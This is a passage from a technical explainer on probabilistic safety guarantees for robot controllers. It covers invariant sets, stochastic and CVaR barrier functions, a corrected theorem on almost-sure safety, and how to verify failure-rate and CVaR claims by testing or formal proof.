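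Under these gusts, the robot eventually leaves every bounded set with probability 1. For example, from any tilt in the allowed set |x| ≤ 5, and whatever the motor does, the next gust has at least a fixed probability p > 0 of pushing the robot out. The probability of staying inside for N steps is therefore at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks to zero as N grows.

A system that is certain to become unsafe eventually can still stay safe for an extremely long time. A robot that always steers back towards upright would stay within 5 degrees for more than 10¹⁶⁰ steps on average, which at 50 steps per second is far longer than the age of the universe. If the standard deviation of the disturbance were 0.5 degrees instead of 0.1, the average would be on the order of a week. The probability of staying safe forever is zero in both cases, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

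The answer also depends on gusts too rare to observe. If we cut the normal distribution off at 0.8, the set |x| ≤ 1 becomes robust and the robot can stay in it forever with probability one, whereas without the cutoff that probability is zero. At 50 steps per second, a gust stronger than 0.8 comes about once in 500,000 years, so no measurement could show which model is right.

### How small risks add up

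Suppose a system fails with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step, independently of what happened before. The probability of at least one failure in N steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ

If the risk of becoming unsafe is one in 10,000 at each control step, the total risk is 1% over 100 steps, 9.5% over 1,000 steps and 63% over 10,000 steps. The G1 humanoid takes 10,000 control steps in 200 seconds. To keep the total risk over those 200 seconds at 1%, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

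A controller that looks only one step ahead can miss this accumulation. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024) warn in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* that limiting the risk over each short interval may still leave a large long-term risk. Calculating the long-term risk directly may take too much computation for real-time decisions.

Risk need not build up at a constant rate, however. At full effort, the balancing robot's distance from the 5-degree limit follows

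5 − x′ = 1.2 · (5 − x) − w

so in still air the distance grows by 20% per step. The first few gusts matter most, because the robot moves away from the limit if it survives them. From a tilt of 4.5, it passes 5 degrees before recovering in fewer than 0.1% of runs. Once it is nearly upright, the risk per step is negligible, so a run of a million steps is hardly more dangerous than a run of a hundred.

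If the risk per step falls fast enough, a system can have a good chance of surviving forever. For example, if the risk is 1% at the first step and halves at every later step, the total risk over an infinite run is at most 2%, by Boole's inequality. The balancing robot has no chance of surviving forever under normally distributed gusts, because its risk per step never falls below p. There is no such lower limit for a robot that can reach a charging dock where nothing can harm it.

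### Sets that hold with a stated probability

Gao and colleagues define invariance with a probability for finite and infinite horizons:

- A set Q is an N-step probabilistic controlled invariant set with probability p if, from every state in Q, some policy keeps the system in Q for N steps with probability at least p.
- A set Q is an infinite-horizon probabilistic controlled invariant set with probability p if, from every state in Q, some policy keeps the system in Q forever with probability at least p.

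Requiring p = 1 for a single step gives back the robust set, apart from disturbances of probability zero.

The best achievable probability of staying in Q follows from a backward recursion. It starts with V_N(x) = 1 for every state in Q and then computes

Vₖ(x) = maxᵤ Σ P(x′ | x, u) · Vₖ₊₁(x′), where the sum covers only next states x′ in Q

A run that leaves Q adds nothing to the sum, even if it returns later. V₀(x) is therefore the highest probability of staying in Q for all N steps, starting from x.

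To find the largest such set within the allowed set, the algorithm removes every state whose V₀ is below p. Some moves that previously stayed inside the set now leave it, so the algorithm recomputes V₀ for the smaller set and repeats until it removes no more states. The recursion for robust sets works the same way, except that it requires a guarantee instead of a probability of at least p.

For the balancing robot with N = 5 and p = 80%, the resulting set is roughly |x| ≤ 4.5. If the robot starts at the edge of this set, it has a 16% chance of leaving at the first step and an 81% chance of staying inside for all five steps.

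This definition is stricter than that of the probabilistic safe sets described with the risk-sensitive ones, which only requires the system to stay in the original allowed set. From a tilt of 4.8, the robot stays within 5 degrees with a probability above 80%, so 4.8 belongs to the probabilistic safe set. It doesn't belong to the invariant set, because a robot at the edge of |x| ≤ 4.8 has a 34% probability of leaving that set at the next step. The advantage of the stricter definition is that whenever the robot is in the invariant set, the next five steps are safe with a probability of at least 80%. A robot that starts in the probabilistic safe set may be at 4.95 after five steps, still within the limit but unlikely to stay within it.

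Gao and colleagues tested the finite-horizon algorithm on an unstable linear system with two state variables, each of which had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The disturbances were normal with a standard deviation of 1/30, and the system had to stay in the set for five steps with probability 80%. The algorithm worked on a grid because the states are continuous, and it stopped after eight rounds. The theory bounds the error from the grid, and the designer can compensate by requiring a higher probability on the grid. Gao and colleagues ignored this error in the example, so the computed set is an approximation.

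The bound on the grid error grows in proportion to the horizon, so the same approach fails for infinite runs. The recursion is also a problem, because in the limit it becomes an equation with the same function V on both sides, and V = 0 everywhere solves it however safe the system is. For systems with finitely many states, Gao and colleagues find the correct solution with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

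The central result on infinite horizons is that a system can stay in a set forever with positive probability only if the set contains a robust set, a region where the system can remain with probability one. Without such a region, the risk of leaving keeps recurring and the probability of having stayed inside falls toward zero. The balancing robot has no bounded robust set under normally distributed gusts, so no bounded set qualifies, even if the required probability p of staying inside is only one in a billion.

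If a robust set does exist, a designer can extend it by adding every state from which some action leads into it with probability at least p. Suppose we cut off the robot's normally distributed gusts at 0.3, which makes |x| ≤ 3.5 robust again. With p = 80%, the extended set reaches a tilt of 3.68. The largest possible set again reaches about 4.5, much further, because it also counts runs that take two or more steps to return. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not generally find the largest set.

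Another example is a mobile robot on a 4 × 4 grid with four possible headings, which gives 64 states. A command to drive forward works with probability 80%, and otherwise the robot drifts left or right. Some cells contain obstacles, and one cell holds the robot permanently once it enters. The algorithm looks for the largest set in which the robot can stay clear of obstacles forever with probability 90%. Such a set is possible because the holding cell is itself a robust set.

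For larger systems, a designer may have to settle for bounds on the probability of staying safe indefinitely. *A Framework for Safe Probabilistic Invariance Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) notes that some earlier methods could compute only lower bounds, and develops upper bounds too. A low lower bound may mean that the system is dangerous or that the method is too conservative, but if the upper bound is close to it, the system is dangerous.

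### Barrier functions as a bet against the house

A barrier function can replace the recursion over all states with a test of single steps. Let R(x) be a risk score that is never negative and is at least 1 everywhere outside the set. Suppose that inside the set the policy never lets the score rise on average:

E[R(x′) | x] ≤ R(x)

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale. It behaves like the money of a gambler in a casino whose games are fair or worse. Suppose the gambler starts with R(x₀) and stops on reaching 1. On average the gambler can't end up with more than R(x₀), and every gambler who reached the target holds at least 1. The share who ever reach it is therefore at most R(x₀). For the system, this means

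P(ever leaving the set) ≤ R(x₀)

If the score starts at 0.02, the probability of failure over an infinite run is thus at most 2%. This bound comes from a form of Doob's martingale inequality, which, unlike Boole's inequality, doesn't add up a failure probability for every step.

No useful score of this kind exists for the balancing robot with normal gusts, because the robot is certain to leave in the end. The usual remedy is to let the score rise by up to a small amount c per step on average. The bound then covers a finite horizon:

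P(leaving within N steps) ≤ R(x₀) + cN

The function R(x) = x²/25 reaches 1 at 5 degrees. Near upright, the motor can cancel the tilt, leaving only the effect of the gust, so the average score after the step is 0.01/25 = 0.0004. Setting c = 0.0004 also suffices at larger tilts. For a robot that starts upright, the bound is 4% for 100 steps and 20% for 500. At 2,500 steps it reaches 100% and is no longer useful.

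The true probability is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰ even for a million steps, so this choice of score makes the bound far too cautious. A score built from the normal distribution, which stays almost flat until close to 5 degrees and then rises steeply, brings c below 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The best score would be the exact probability of leaving, which the backward recursion computes. A designer who can't run the recursion has to guess the shape of the score, and a poor guess can make a safe system look dangerous.

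In continuous time, engineers often keep the ordinary barrier function h and apply the barrier condition to its average rate of change:

average rate of change of h ≥ −k · h

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, use this condition to bound the probability of staying in the set up to time T. If h₀ is the starting value of h and h_max is its largest value, then

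P(staying in the set until time T) ≥ (h₀/h_max) · e^(−kT)

The paper prints h_max in place of k in the exponent, which can't be right, since the bound would then depend on the units of h. With k = 1 per second and the best possible starting state, the bound is 37% after one second and 0.005% after ten. Wang, Meng and colleagues therefore propose the stricter condition with k = 0, which does not allow h to fall on average. The bound is then h₀/h_max at any later time.

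The stricter condition can't hold at every state if noise acts at every state. Where h is highest, a disturbance in any direction lowers h, so the average value of h falls whatever action is taken. This agrees with the result of Gao and colleagues, since a bound that never decays requires some states where the noise cannot make the system unsafe.

### The theorem that promised too much

For a while, control engineers appeared to have a much stronger result. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) considered systems with continuous random noise and the condition above with k = 1. One of its theorems stated that a system that meets this condition at every moment stays in the set forever with probability one. The corresponding theorem for systems without noise is true. The extension seemed to make safety certain, even though the condition doesn't require any unusually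 strong action near the boundary.

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) pointed out in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* that the theorem contradicted another published result, which implied a positive probability of leaving the set. They confirmed the problem using a one-dimensional system that satisfies the condition but can still leave the set.

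The following year, Clark joined in the correction as a co-author of *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), which gave a counterexample with no controller. Let the state x be a Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and let the set be x ≥ 0 with h(x) = x. A Brownian motion has no tendency to rise or fall, so the average rate of change of h is zero. Since −h is at most zero in the set, the condition holds everywhere in it. If the theorem were true, a Brownian motion that starts at or above zero would never become negative.

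This is false. If the system starts at x = 1 with noise of unit strength, the probability of reaching zero is 32% within one unit of time and 92% within 100, and it approaches 100% as time goes on. The condition controls only the average movement, which is far smaller than the random movement near the boundary.

The error is in how the proof divides time. Clark picked a level slightly above zero and split time into alternating periods in which h is above or below it. The proof then showed that a bound holds in one period after another, which works only if the periods together cover all of time. But when a Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any interval afterwards, however short. So and colleagues show that all the crossing times in the proof are therefore the same moment, and the bound is proved only up to that moment. They list five later papers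 that used the guarantee.

A related theorem in Clark's paper still holds, although it relied on the same kind of proof. It concerns reciprocal barrier functions such as B = 1/h, which grow to infinity at the boundary. If the average rate of change of B stays below a suitable limit, B remains finite and the system can't reach the boundary. Because So and colleagues couldn't repair the original proof or find a counterexample, they proved the theorem in a different way.

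They also translated this condition back into one for h. Let m be the average rate of change of h and s the strength of the noise in h. Up to a term that vanishes at the boundary, the controller must ensure that

m ≥ s²/h

The required push away from the boundary thus grows without limit as h approaches zero. Wang, Meng and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a system whose state x drifts upwards at rate x + u and must stay below 1. Without noise, a control of −1 at the boundary is enough. With noise of strength 0.1, the formula requires about −2 at a distance of 0.01 from the boundary, −11 at 0.001 and −101 at 0.0001. (Their own version doubles the noise term because it omits a factor of ½.)

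A push that grows without limit near the boundary isn't sufficient either, unless it grows fast enough. In the case that So and colleagues consider, the push is s² · g/hᵖ, where g is a positive constant. The system still reaches the boundary with positive probability if p is below 1, but it never does if p is above 1, or if p equals 1 and g is at least ½. For example, with s = 1, a push of 1/h is sufficient but a push of 1/√h is not, although both become infinite at the boundary.

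No motor can supply the infinite force needed to keep a system inside its safe set with certainty. Nishimura and Hoshino explain that the only general alternative is for the noise to vanish at the set's boundary, which a designer can rarely arrange. They also propose a barrier function that guarantees a stated probability of staying in the set. For most machines with normally distributed noise, the strongest claim that can be justified is a probability of staying safe over a finite horizon.

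### CVaR barrier functions

A barrier condition can also look at the worst gusts instead of the average one. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, work in discrete time and require that

average of h(x′) over the worst share α of disturbances ≥ (1 − r) · h(x)

with r between 0 and 1. As α approaches zero, this becomes the robust barrier condition. A safety filter then applies the condition to the actions of an existing controller.

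For the balancing robot with normal gusts and α = 5%, the worst 5% of outward gusts average 0.206. The filter can treat this figure as if it were the strongest gust, which gives

1.2b − 1 + 0.206 ≤ b, so b ≤ 3.97

The set |x| ≤ 3.97 is larger than the robust set for gusts up to 0.3. The robot has a 2% probability of leaving this larger set at the next step when it is at the set's edge.

Ahmadi and colleagues tested their filter in a detailed simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot. The filter used a simple linear model in which the controller chooses the length of each footstep. They measured how far this model deviates from the full model over several hours of simulated walking. The filter treated a finite sample of these deviations as equally likely disturbances.

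In the first test, Cassie walked straight towards a wall. The existing controller didn't account for the wall, and the robot walked into it. With α = 99.9%, which is practically the ordinary average, the filter stopped the robot at the wall, but the deviations still carried it past the limit. With α = 10%, the robot kept its distance from the wall. In two further tests with α = 50%, it walked along a slanted wall and followed a winding path between two walls without touching them.

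These tests show that a lower tail level makes the robot more cautious, as it should. The paper shows single walks and reports no failure rates, so the tests don't establish how often Cassie would hit a wall. The paper's printed formula for CVaR is also wrong, because it averages the highest values of h, which are the safest outcomes. *Safe Control for Nonlinear Systems with Stochastic Uncertainty* (Singletary, Ahmadi and Ames, 2022) gives the correct version.

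Singletary and colleagues extend the method to any coherent risk measure and to nonlinear systems, and apply it to a simulated pole on a cart. For a system that starts outside the set, they use a stronger condition that makes the risk-adjusted value of h rise towards a small positive target e, closing at least a fixed share of the gap at every step. If h starts at −1, the target is 0.1 and the gap shrinks by 10% per step, the risk-adjusted value reaches zero within 23 steps. This assumes the motor is strong enough to meet the condition throughout.

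### What a one-step limit promises for a long run

The theorem behind CVaR barrier functions is that if the barrier condition holds at every state, the nested CVaR of h is non-negative at every later time. This applies to each time separately, so it doesn't give the probability that a whole run stays in the safe set.

The one-step condition implies only a weak lower bound on the probability of staying safe for N steps. If the average of the worst 5% of next values of h is non-negative, h becomes negative with probability at most 5%. A run still in the set therefore stays there for the next step with probability at least 95%, and for N steps with probability at least 0.95ᴺ. This bound is about 60% for 10 steps and 0.6% for 100. Guaranteeing 99% over the G1's 500 steps with this bound would require a tail level of about 0.002%.

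The actual risk can come close to this kind of accumulation. Suppose the balancing robot's task rewards leaning, and the learned policy makes it lean as far as the filter permits. With r = 1, the filter lets the policy aim for a tilt of 3.76 at every step, where there is a 2% chance that a strong gust carries the robot past 3.97. Half of all runs leave the set within 35 steps, and nearly all do within 500. The same filter leaves a policy that keeps the robot upright unchanged, and under that policy the robot almost never leaves the set. The filter's 5% limit is the same in both cases, so the long-run risk depends on how often the policy takes the robot to the edge.

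The theorem also stops applying once the robot leaves the set. The proof assumes that the condition holds at every state, including those outside the set, but beyond 3.97 the robot's motor is too weak to satisfy it. The filter then has no valid action, so the designer has to provide a fallback, such as running the motor at full effort towards upright.

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safe Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Liu and Belta, 2025) addresses both this lack of valid actions and the delay before an action takes effect. In many machines, an action changes the distance to an obstacle only after several steps. Steering a vehicle, for example, first changes its heading and only later its position. The paper's condition therefore looks ahead by as many steps as the action needs to take effect, and includes the disturbances that enter during those steps. It also multiplies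 the barrier function by a positive factor, which the controller can change from step to step to loosen the condition when it would otherwise conflict with the limits of the motor.

Liu and Belta simulated a vehicle driving around a circular obstacle in 50 steps, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.2 in its position, heading and speed. The vehicle avoided the obstacle with a tail level of 10%, but drove into the forbidden area when the tail level was too high or when the controller ignored the noise. Only the adaptive method found a valid action at every step. The two controllers without the adjustable factor completed the drive only after Liu and Belta widened the limits on steering and force.

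The controller represented the noise by 20 samples, so a tail level of 10% means the average over the two worst samples. A disturbance that occurs once in a thousand steps will usually be missing from those 20. The plots show one path for each setting, which demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure a failure rate.

Other researchers adjust the tail level. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) does this for robots that move among people and other moving obstacles, and reports low collision rates without excessive caution. *DiffCVaR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt the level. A variable tail level makes the long-run guarantee harder to state, because the probability of staying safe for a whole run becomes a product of different factors that depend on the path.

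### Comparing the methods in one framework

Researchers have developed these methods with different models and assumptions, which makes their results hard to compare. In a master's thesis from 2025, *An Analysis of Probabilistic Positive Invariance for Safety*, Utkarsh Ankit recast five of them as planning problems for a Markov decision process and ran them under similar conditions:

- The probabilistic barrier method uses a barrier function but allows violations with a stated probability.
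- The Lyapunov method uses a function that decreases as the system approaches a resting point. The states from which the system is sure to reach that point form the safe set.
- The primal-dual method adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, here with safety as the only objective.
- The avoid-only method uses dynamic programming to find the policy most likely to avoid unsafe states, whether or not the system achieves anything else.
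- The minimax method plans for the worst disturbance at every step.

Ankit used an alignment score, which measures how well a method's behaviour matches probabilistic positive invariance, and the Jaccard similarity, which measures how much two methods' safe sets overlap. The Jaccard similarity is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so it is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no states.

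The strict barrier and Lyapunov methods gave firm guarantees but shrank the region in which the system could operate. The probabilistic versions, the primal-dual methods and the avoid-only methods applied more broadly but allowed a controlled risk. Minimax was the reference for worst-case safety.

The balancing robot shows the same trade-off. The table lists three of its sets under normally distributed gusts with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probabilities are for a robot that starts at the edge of each set and uses full effort.

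| Set | Basis | Leaves the set at the next step | Passes 5 degrees before recovering | Jaccard similarity to the first set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 3.5 | Robust against gusts up to 0.3 | 0.135% | Less than 10⁻²² | 1 |
| \|x\| ≤ 3.97 | One-step CVaR at 5% | 2% | Less than 10⁻¹¹ | 0.88 |
| \|x\| ≤ 4.5 | Invariant for five steps with probability 80% | 16% | Less than 0.1% | 0.78 |

The similarity scores are all fairly high, but the probabilities of passing 5 degrees differ by a factor of up to 10¹⁹. Two methods can classify most states the same way and still differ on the few at the edge, where nearly all of the risk lies. A comparison of safe sets therefore needs to include both their overlap and the probability of failure. Ankit's results are also limited to versions of the methods recast as planning problems, and a barrier filter running in continuous time on a real machine may behave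 differently.

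## What it takes to verify each kind of claim

An engineer can verify a safety claim about a finished policy by running the policy many times or by calculating with a model of the system. Test runs suit claims about probabilities, such as a VaR limit. They support a CVaR limit only if the engineer has a bound on the losses that doesn't come from the runs, and they cannot prove invariance.

### Counting clean runs

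Suppose a policy completes n independent test runs without a failure. If it fails with probability p, it passes such a test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Verifying that the policy fails in at most 1 run in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. For the G1's ten-second episodes, that is three and a half days of uninterrupted walking. For hour-long runs, it is more than three years, and short runs can't replace long ones because risk accumulates with each step. The approximation is slightly too high for small n. Ten runs without a failure, as in Kim and Oh's test of the Jackal robot, are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

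A policy is likely to pass only if it is much safer than the claim requires. A policy that fails in exactly 1 run in 10,000 has only a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-run test. To have a 90% chance, it must fail in no more than about 1 run in 285,000.

The engineer also has to fix the number of runs and allowed failures in advance. With one failure the bound rises to about 4.74/n, so the claim needs 47,400 runs with at most one failure. If the engineer extends the test to 47,400 runs only after seeing a failure in the first 30,000, a policy that fails in 1 run in 10,000 passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Testing many policies and keeping one that passes is worse. If 20 policies all fail in 1 run in 10,000, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

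### Calculating the probability from a model

With a known model, the engineer can calculate the probability of failure, and the effort doesn't depend on how rare failures are. Schmid and Lygeros (2022), in *Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming*, apply the backward recursion for probabilistic invariant sets to the allowed set. They compute the highest and lowest probabilities of staying inside it across all policies. If the lowest is high enough, the claim holds for every policy, and the engineer can retrain without repeating the analysis. For continuous states, the exact calculation has infinitely many unknowns, so they approximate it with linear programs.

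In *Safety Assurance of Stochastic Systems*, Yongxin Chen (2025) avoids calculating over all states by separating the noise from the rest of the problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, a noisy run and a noise-free run from the same start stay within a distance r of each other up to the horizon. The engineer removes a strip of width r from the edge of the allowed set and proves that the noise-free system stays in what remains.

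The width r grows only with the square root of log(1/δ). Lowering δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 widens the strip by at most 41%, whereas verification by testing would need a hundred times as many clean runs. The method needs known limits on the strength of the noise and on how fast neighbouring runs move apart. If the runs do move apart, the strip widens exponentially with time.

### Why CVaR needs a limit on the loss

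A VaR limit is a chance constraint, so it can also be verified by counting the runs that exceed the limit. If 59 runs all stay within c, the VaR at 5% is at most c with 95% confidence (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). The largest of 59 losses is therefore a 95% confidence upper bound on the VaR at 5%, however the losses are distributed.

No number of test runs is enough by itself to verify a claim about CVaR. If policy A gains an extra failure with a cost of 10⁸ and a probability of 10⁻⁵, its CVaR at 5% rises from 10 to about 20,010, because the new failure adds 10⁻⁵ × 10⁸/0.05 = 20,000. But a test of 10,000 runs misses the failure nine times in ten, and the data then look like those from the original policy.

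A longer test can miss only rarer failures, but those failures can still raise the CVaR without limit. For any number of runs n, a failure with probability 1/(100n) per run stays hidden in 99% of tests, and its cost can be large enough to push the CVaR above any given figure. The same is true of the expected cost, which is the CVaR over the worst 100% of outcomes.

The engineer has to know a maximum loss M in advance. If the loss is the number of unsafe steps, M can be the length of the horizon. If the loss is financial, the price of a new robot limits the repair bill, but not the cost of damage to whatever the robot falls on.

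If losses cannot exceed a maximum M, zero-loss runs do give a bound on the CVaR. After n runs with zero loss, the probability of a loss is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. In the worst case every loss equals M, so the CVaR is at most 3M/(αn). The table gives the number of zero-loss runs that each claim needs at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Largest possible loss | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| VaR at 5% is at most 10 | Any | 59 |
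| CVaR at 5% is at most 10 | 100 | 600 |
| CVaR at 5% is at most 10 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| CVaR at 5% is at most 10 | Unlimited | No number is enough |

### Concentration bounds for CVaR

Most tests produce losses of various sizes. A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, limits how far the observed shares can be from the true probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of exceeding any threshold is at most η above the observed share, where

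η = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

In the worst case, every run in this extra share η has the maximum loss M, so the true CVaR is at most ηM/α above the sample CVaR. At α = 5%, the engineer needs about 60,000 runs to reduce this margin to a tenth of M with 95% confidence.

*PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a tighter bound for losses between 0 and 1. If C is the true CVaR and Ĉ the sample CVaR, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

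C − Ĉ ≤ max{ √(12C·k/5), 3k } + C · ( √(k/2) + k/3 ), where k = ln(1/δ)/(αn)

The number of runs now matters only through αn, the number of runs in the tail. The true CVaR, C, appears on both sides, but the engineer can test a proposed limit by substituting it for C. Suppose losses can't exceed 100, the CVaR limit is 20, and the policy passes if its sample CVaR is at most 10. This test needs about 5,200 runs, 260 of them in the tail. That is far fewer than 60,000, but about 90 times as many as the test of a VaR limit needs.

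If losses have no maximum, a proof can rely on an assumption about the tail instead. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) assumes that large losses become rare about as quickly as in a normal distribution. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) allows heavier tails and assumes only a limit on a moment (the average of the loss raised to some power above 1). Its proof cuts the losses off at a chosen level, applies a bound for limited losses to what remains, and accounts separately for the probability of exceeding the cutoff.

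A limit on a moment of the loss bounds how much losses larger than any observed can add to the CVaR. Suppose the root-mean-square loss is at most 10. After 10,000 runs, a further run exceeds the largest loss so far with probability at most 0.03%, at 95% confidence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such runs add at most 10 × √0.0003/0.05, or about 3.5, to the CVaR. The assumption excludes the failure with a loss of 10⁸, which would by itself raise the root-mean-square loss to 316,000. But the runs can't confirm the assumption, because they would probably miss that failure.

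In reinforcement learning, the assumption about the tail is often built into the critic. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate CVaR with a critic that assumes normally distributed costs, as WCSAC does, and restrict the robot's actions accordingly. (Their printed formula multiplies by the variance instead of the standard deviation.) During training, the method also adjusts the CVaR threshold according to whether the observed cost is above or below a budget. This may make training safer, but a policy that meets the adjusted threshold may not meet a CVaR limit fixed in advance, so an engineer still has to test the finished policy.

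### Two results from finance

In 2010, Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo showed that VaR estimated directly from past losses is less sensitive to extreme data than CVaR. Suppose the largest loss in a test of 1,000 runs is 100, and someone changes it to a million. The sample VaR at 5% stays the same, but the sample CVaR, which averages the 50 worst runs, rises by 999,900/50, or about 20,000.

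This insensitivity is useful if the million comes from a faulty sensor and harmful if it was a real accident. The insensitivity also depends on how VaR is estimated, as Cont and colleagues stress. If the engineer fits a normal distribution to the same 1,000 losses, the one changed value raises the standard deviation to about 31,600 and the estimated VaR to about 53,000, which is more than the sample CVaR. Even the sample VaR is unstable if few losses lie near the cutoff. For a robot that loses 100 with a probability of exactly 5% and nothing otherwise, the sample VaR is 0 or 100 depending on chance.

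The other result, which Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011, is that no score for forecasts of CVaR alone always gives the true value the lowest expected score. An engineer therefore has no such score for deciding from later runs which of two teams better predicted a robot's CVaR. For an average, the engineer can use squared error. For VaR at 5%, the engineer can use a score that adds 0.95 for each unit by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short.

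Policy B shows why. Its CVaR at 5% is 20, the same as that of a policy that always loses 20. If a score existed, 20 would be the best forecast for each policy. It would also be the best forecast when a coin toss before each run chooses between them, because the expected score is then the average of the two policies' expected scores. But the CVaR of this mixture is 28, because its worst 5% consists of the 0.5% of runs that lose 100 and 4.5% that lose 20.

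Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel found in 2016 that a score does exist for VaR and CVaR together. If v is the forecast of VaR and e > 0 the forecast of CVaR, one such score is

( v + max(L − v, 0)/α ) / e + ln e

The expression in the large brackets comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, so its lowest average is the CVaR, C. The remaining expression, C/e + ln e, is lowest at e = C. For policy B with v = 0, the correct forecast of 20 has an expected score of 4.00, compared with 4.30 for a forecast of 10 and 4.19 for a forecast of 40.

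If losses have a maximum, we can therefore use the concentration bounds to test a CVaR limit despite Gneiting's result, because they don't involve comparing forecasts. Comparing forecasts with a joint score still requires enough data. In nine out of ten tests of 10,000 runs each, a forecast that ignores the failure with a loss of 10⁸ would score better than one that includes it.

### Checking a barrier over all states

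A single run that leaves a set disproves invariance, but no number of runs that stay inside can prove it. The balancing robot's policy might push the wrong way only at tilts between 3.000 and 3.001 degrees, and a long test may miss this fault if few runs pass through that interval. Testing single steps from random tilts has the same weakness. If a million such tests all succeed, we can be about 95% confident that at most 3 in a million tilts are faulty, but the policy may steer the robot towards those tilts.

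*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) tests a learned barrier function for a quadrotor. The barrier met its condition on at least 99.9% of the states checked away from hover and on 99.1% of those checked at hover. In 576 simulated runs that used only the barrier and its safety filter, the quadrotor still collided 5 times, by at most 6.6 centimetres. With an extra check at each time step and an emergency brake, it never collided. The paper says this result depends on uncertified mechanisms as well as the barrier.

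A proof has to cover every state, but it can treat whole regions at once. Suppose the balancing robot uses full effort at all tilts from 3 to 3.5 degrees. With gusts of up to 0.3, the next tilt is at least 1.2 × 3 − 1.3 = 2.3 and at most 1.2 × 3.5 − 0.7 = 3.5. This calculation covers infinitely many tilts and every permitted gust.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to barriers represented by neural networks. The method divides the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For each region, it computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its slope and the dynamics. If the bounds show that the barrier condition holds throughout the region, the region is verified. If they show a violation, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise, the algorithm splits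 the region along its longest edge and checks each part. The hardest benchmark required 3 million regions. On one network, the method took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for an established solver.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses an exact test for networks built from ReLU units, whose output consists of flat pieces. The set defined by such a network is positively invariant if and only if the system never moves outwards at the set's boundary on any of these pieces, which is Nagumo's condition applied piece by piece. The algorithm finds one piece that contains part of the boundary, then moves through neighbouring pieces until it has found all those that do. It proved 17 of 24 trained networks to be valid barriers and 7 to be invalid, so training alone does not guarantee a valid barrier.

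Other methods combine the proof with training. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a common approach, which searches for states that violate the condition and adds them to the training data. It also describes training directly on the verifier's bounds, which produces networks that are easier to verify. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) goes further by computing the training loss over whole regions, so that a loss of zero is itself a proof. This method succeeded in all ten training runs on each of 13 benchmarks, but only with a suitable network for each. The simplest network never worked on a benchmark with exponential dynamics.

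Much larger systems can be verified if they have a helpful structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies monotone systems, in which raising a state or input variable never lowers any variable at the next step. In road traffic, for example, more cars now never means fewer cars later. If the fullest road in a group stays below the limit, all emptier ones do too, so the engineer only has to check the extreme corners of each region. The method certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables using 13,666 simulator queries, whereas a grid with just two points per variable would need 2¹³⁶⁵⁹ queries.

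| Method | State variables in the largest system | Time for that system | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | 4 | At most 36 minutes | Systems with control inputs |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | Up to 8.6 hours | ReLU networks, no inputs or disturbances |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 9 | About 1 second | No inputs or disturbances |
| Alavi and colleagues | 13,659 | 13 minutes | Monotone systems that are unsafe only at high values |

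The restriction in the last row means that the method can't be applied directly to a humanoid, which can fall to the left as well as to the right. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but an engineer would still have to find an embedding precise enough for a proof. The general methods do not yet scale to the 20 or more variables that learned controllers often handle.

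### When the model is wrong

All these calculations, and all test runs in a simulator, are about a model. Suppose that for every threshold, the real probability of exceeding it is at most ε = 1% higher than in the simulator. The effect on each claim is different:

- The real failure probability may be 1% higher than the simulated one. A claim of 1 in 10,000 is then out of reach, however many simulated runs succeed.
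- The real VaR at 5% is at most the simulated VaR at 4%. For policies A and B, this changes nothing.
- For the real CVaR, the engineer has to assume that the extra 1% of runs lose the maximum. If policy A can lose up to 100, the bound on its CVaR at 5% rises from 10 to (0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 10)/0.05 = 28.

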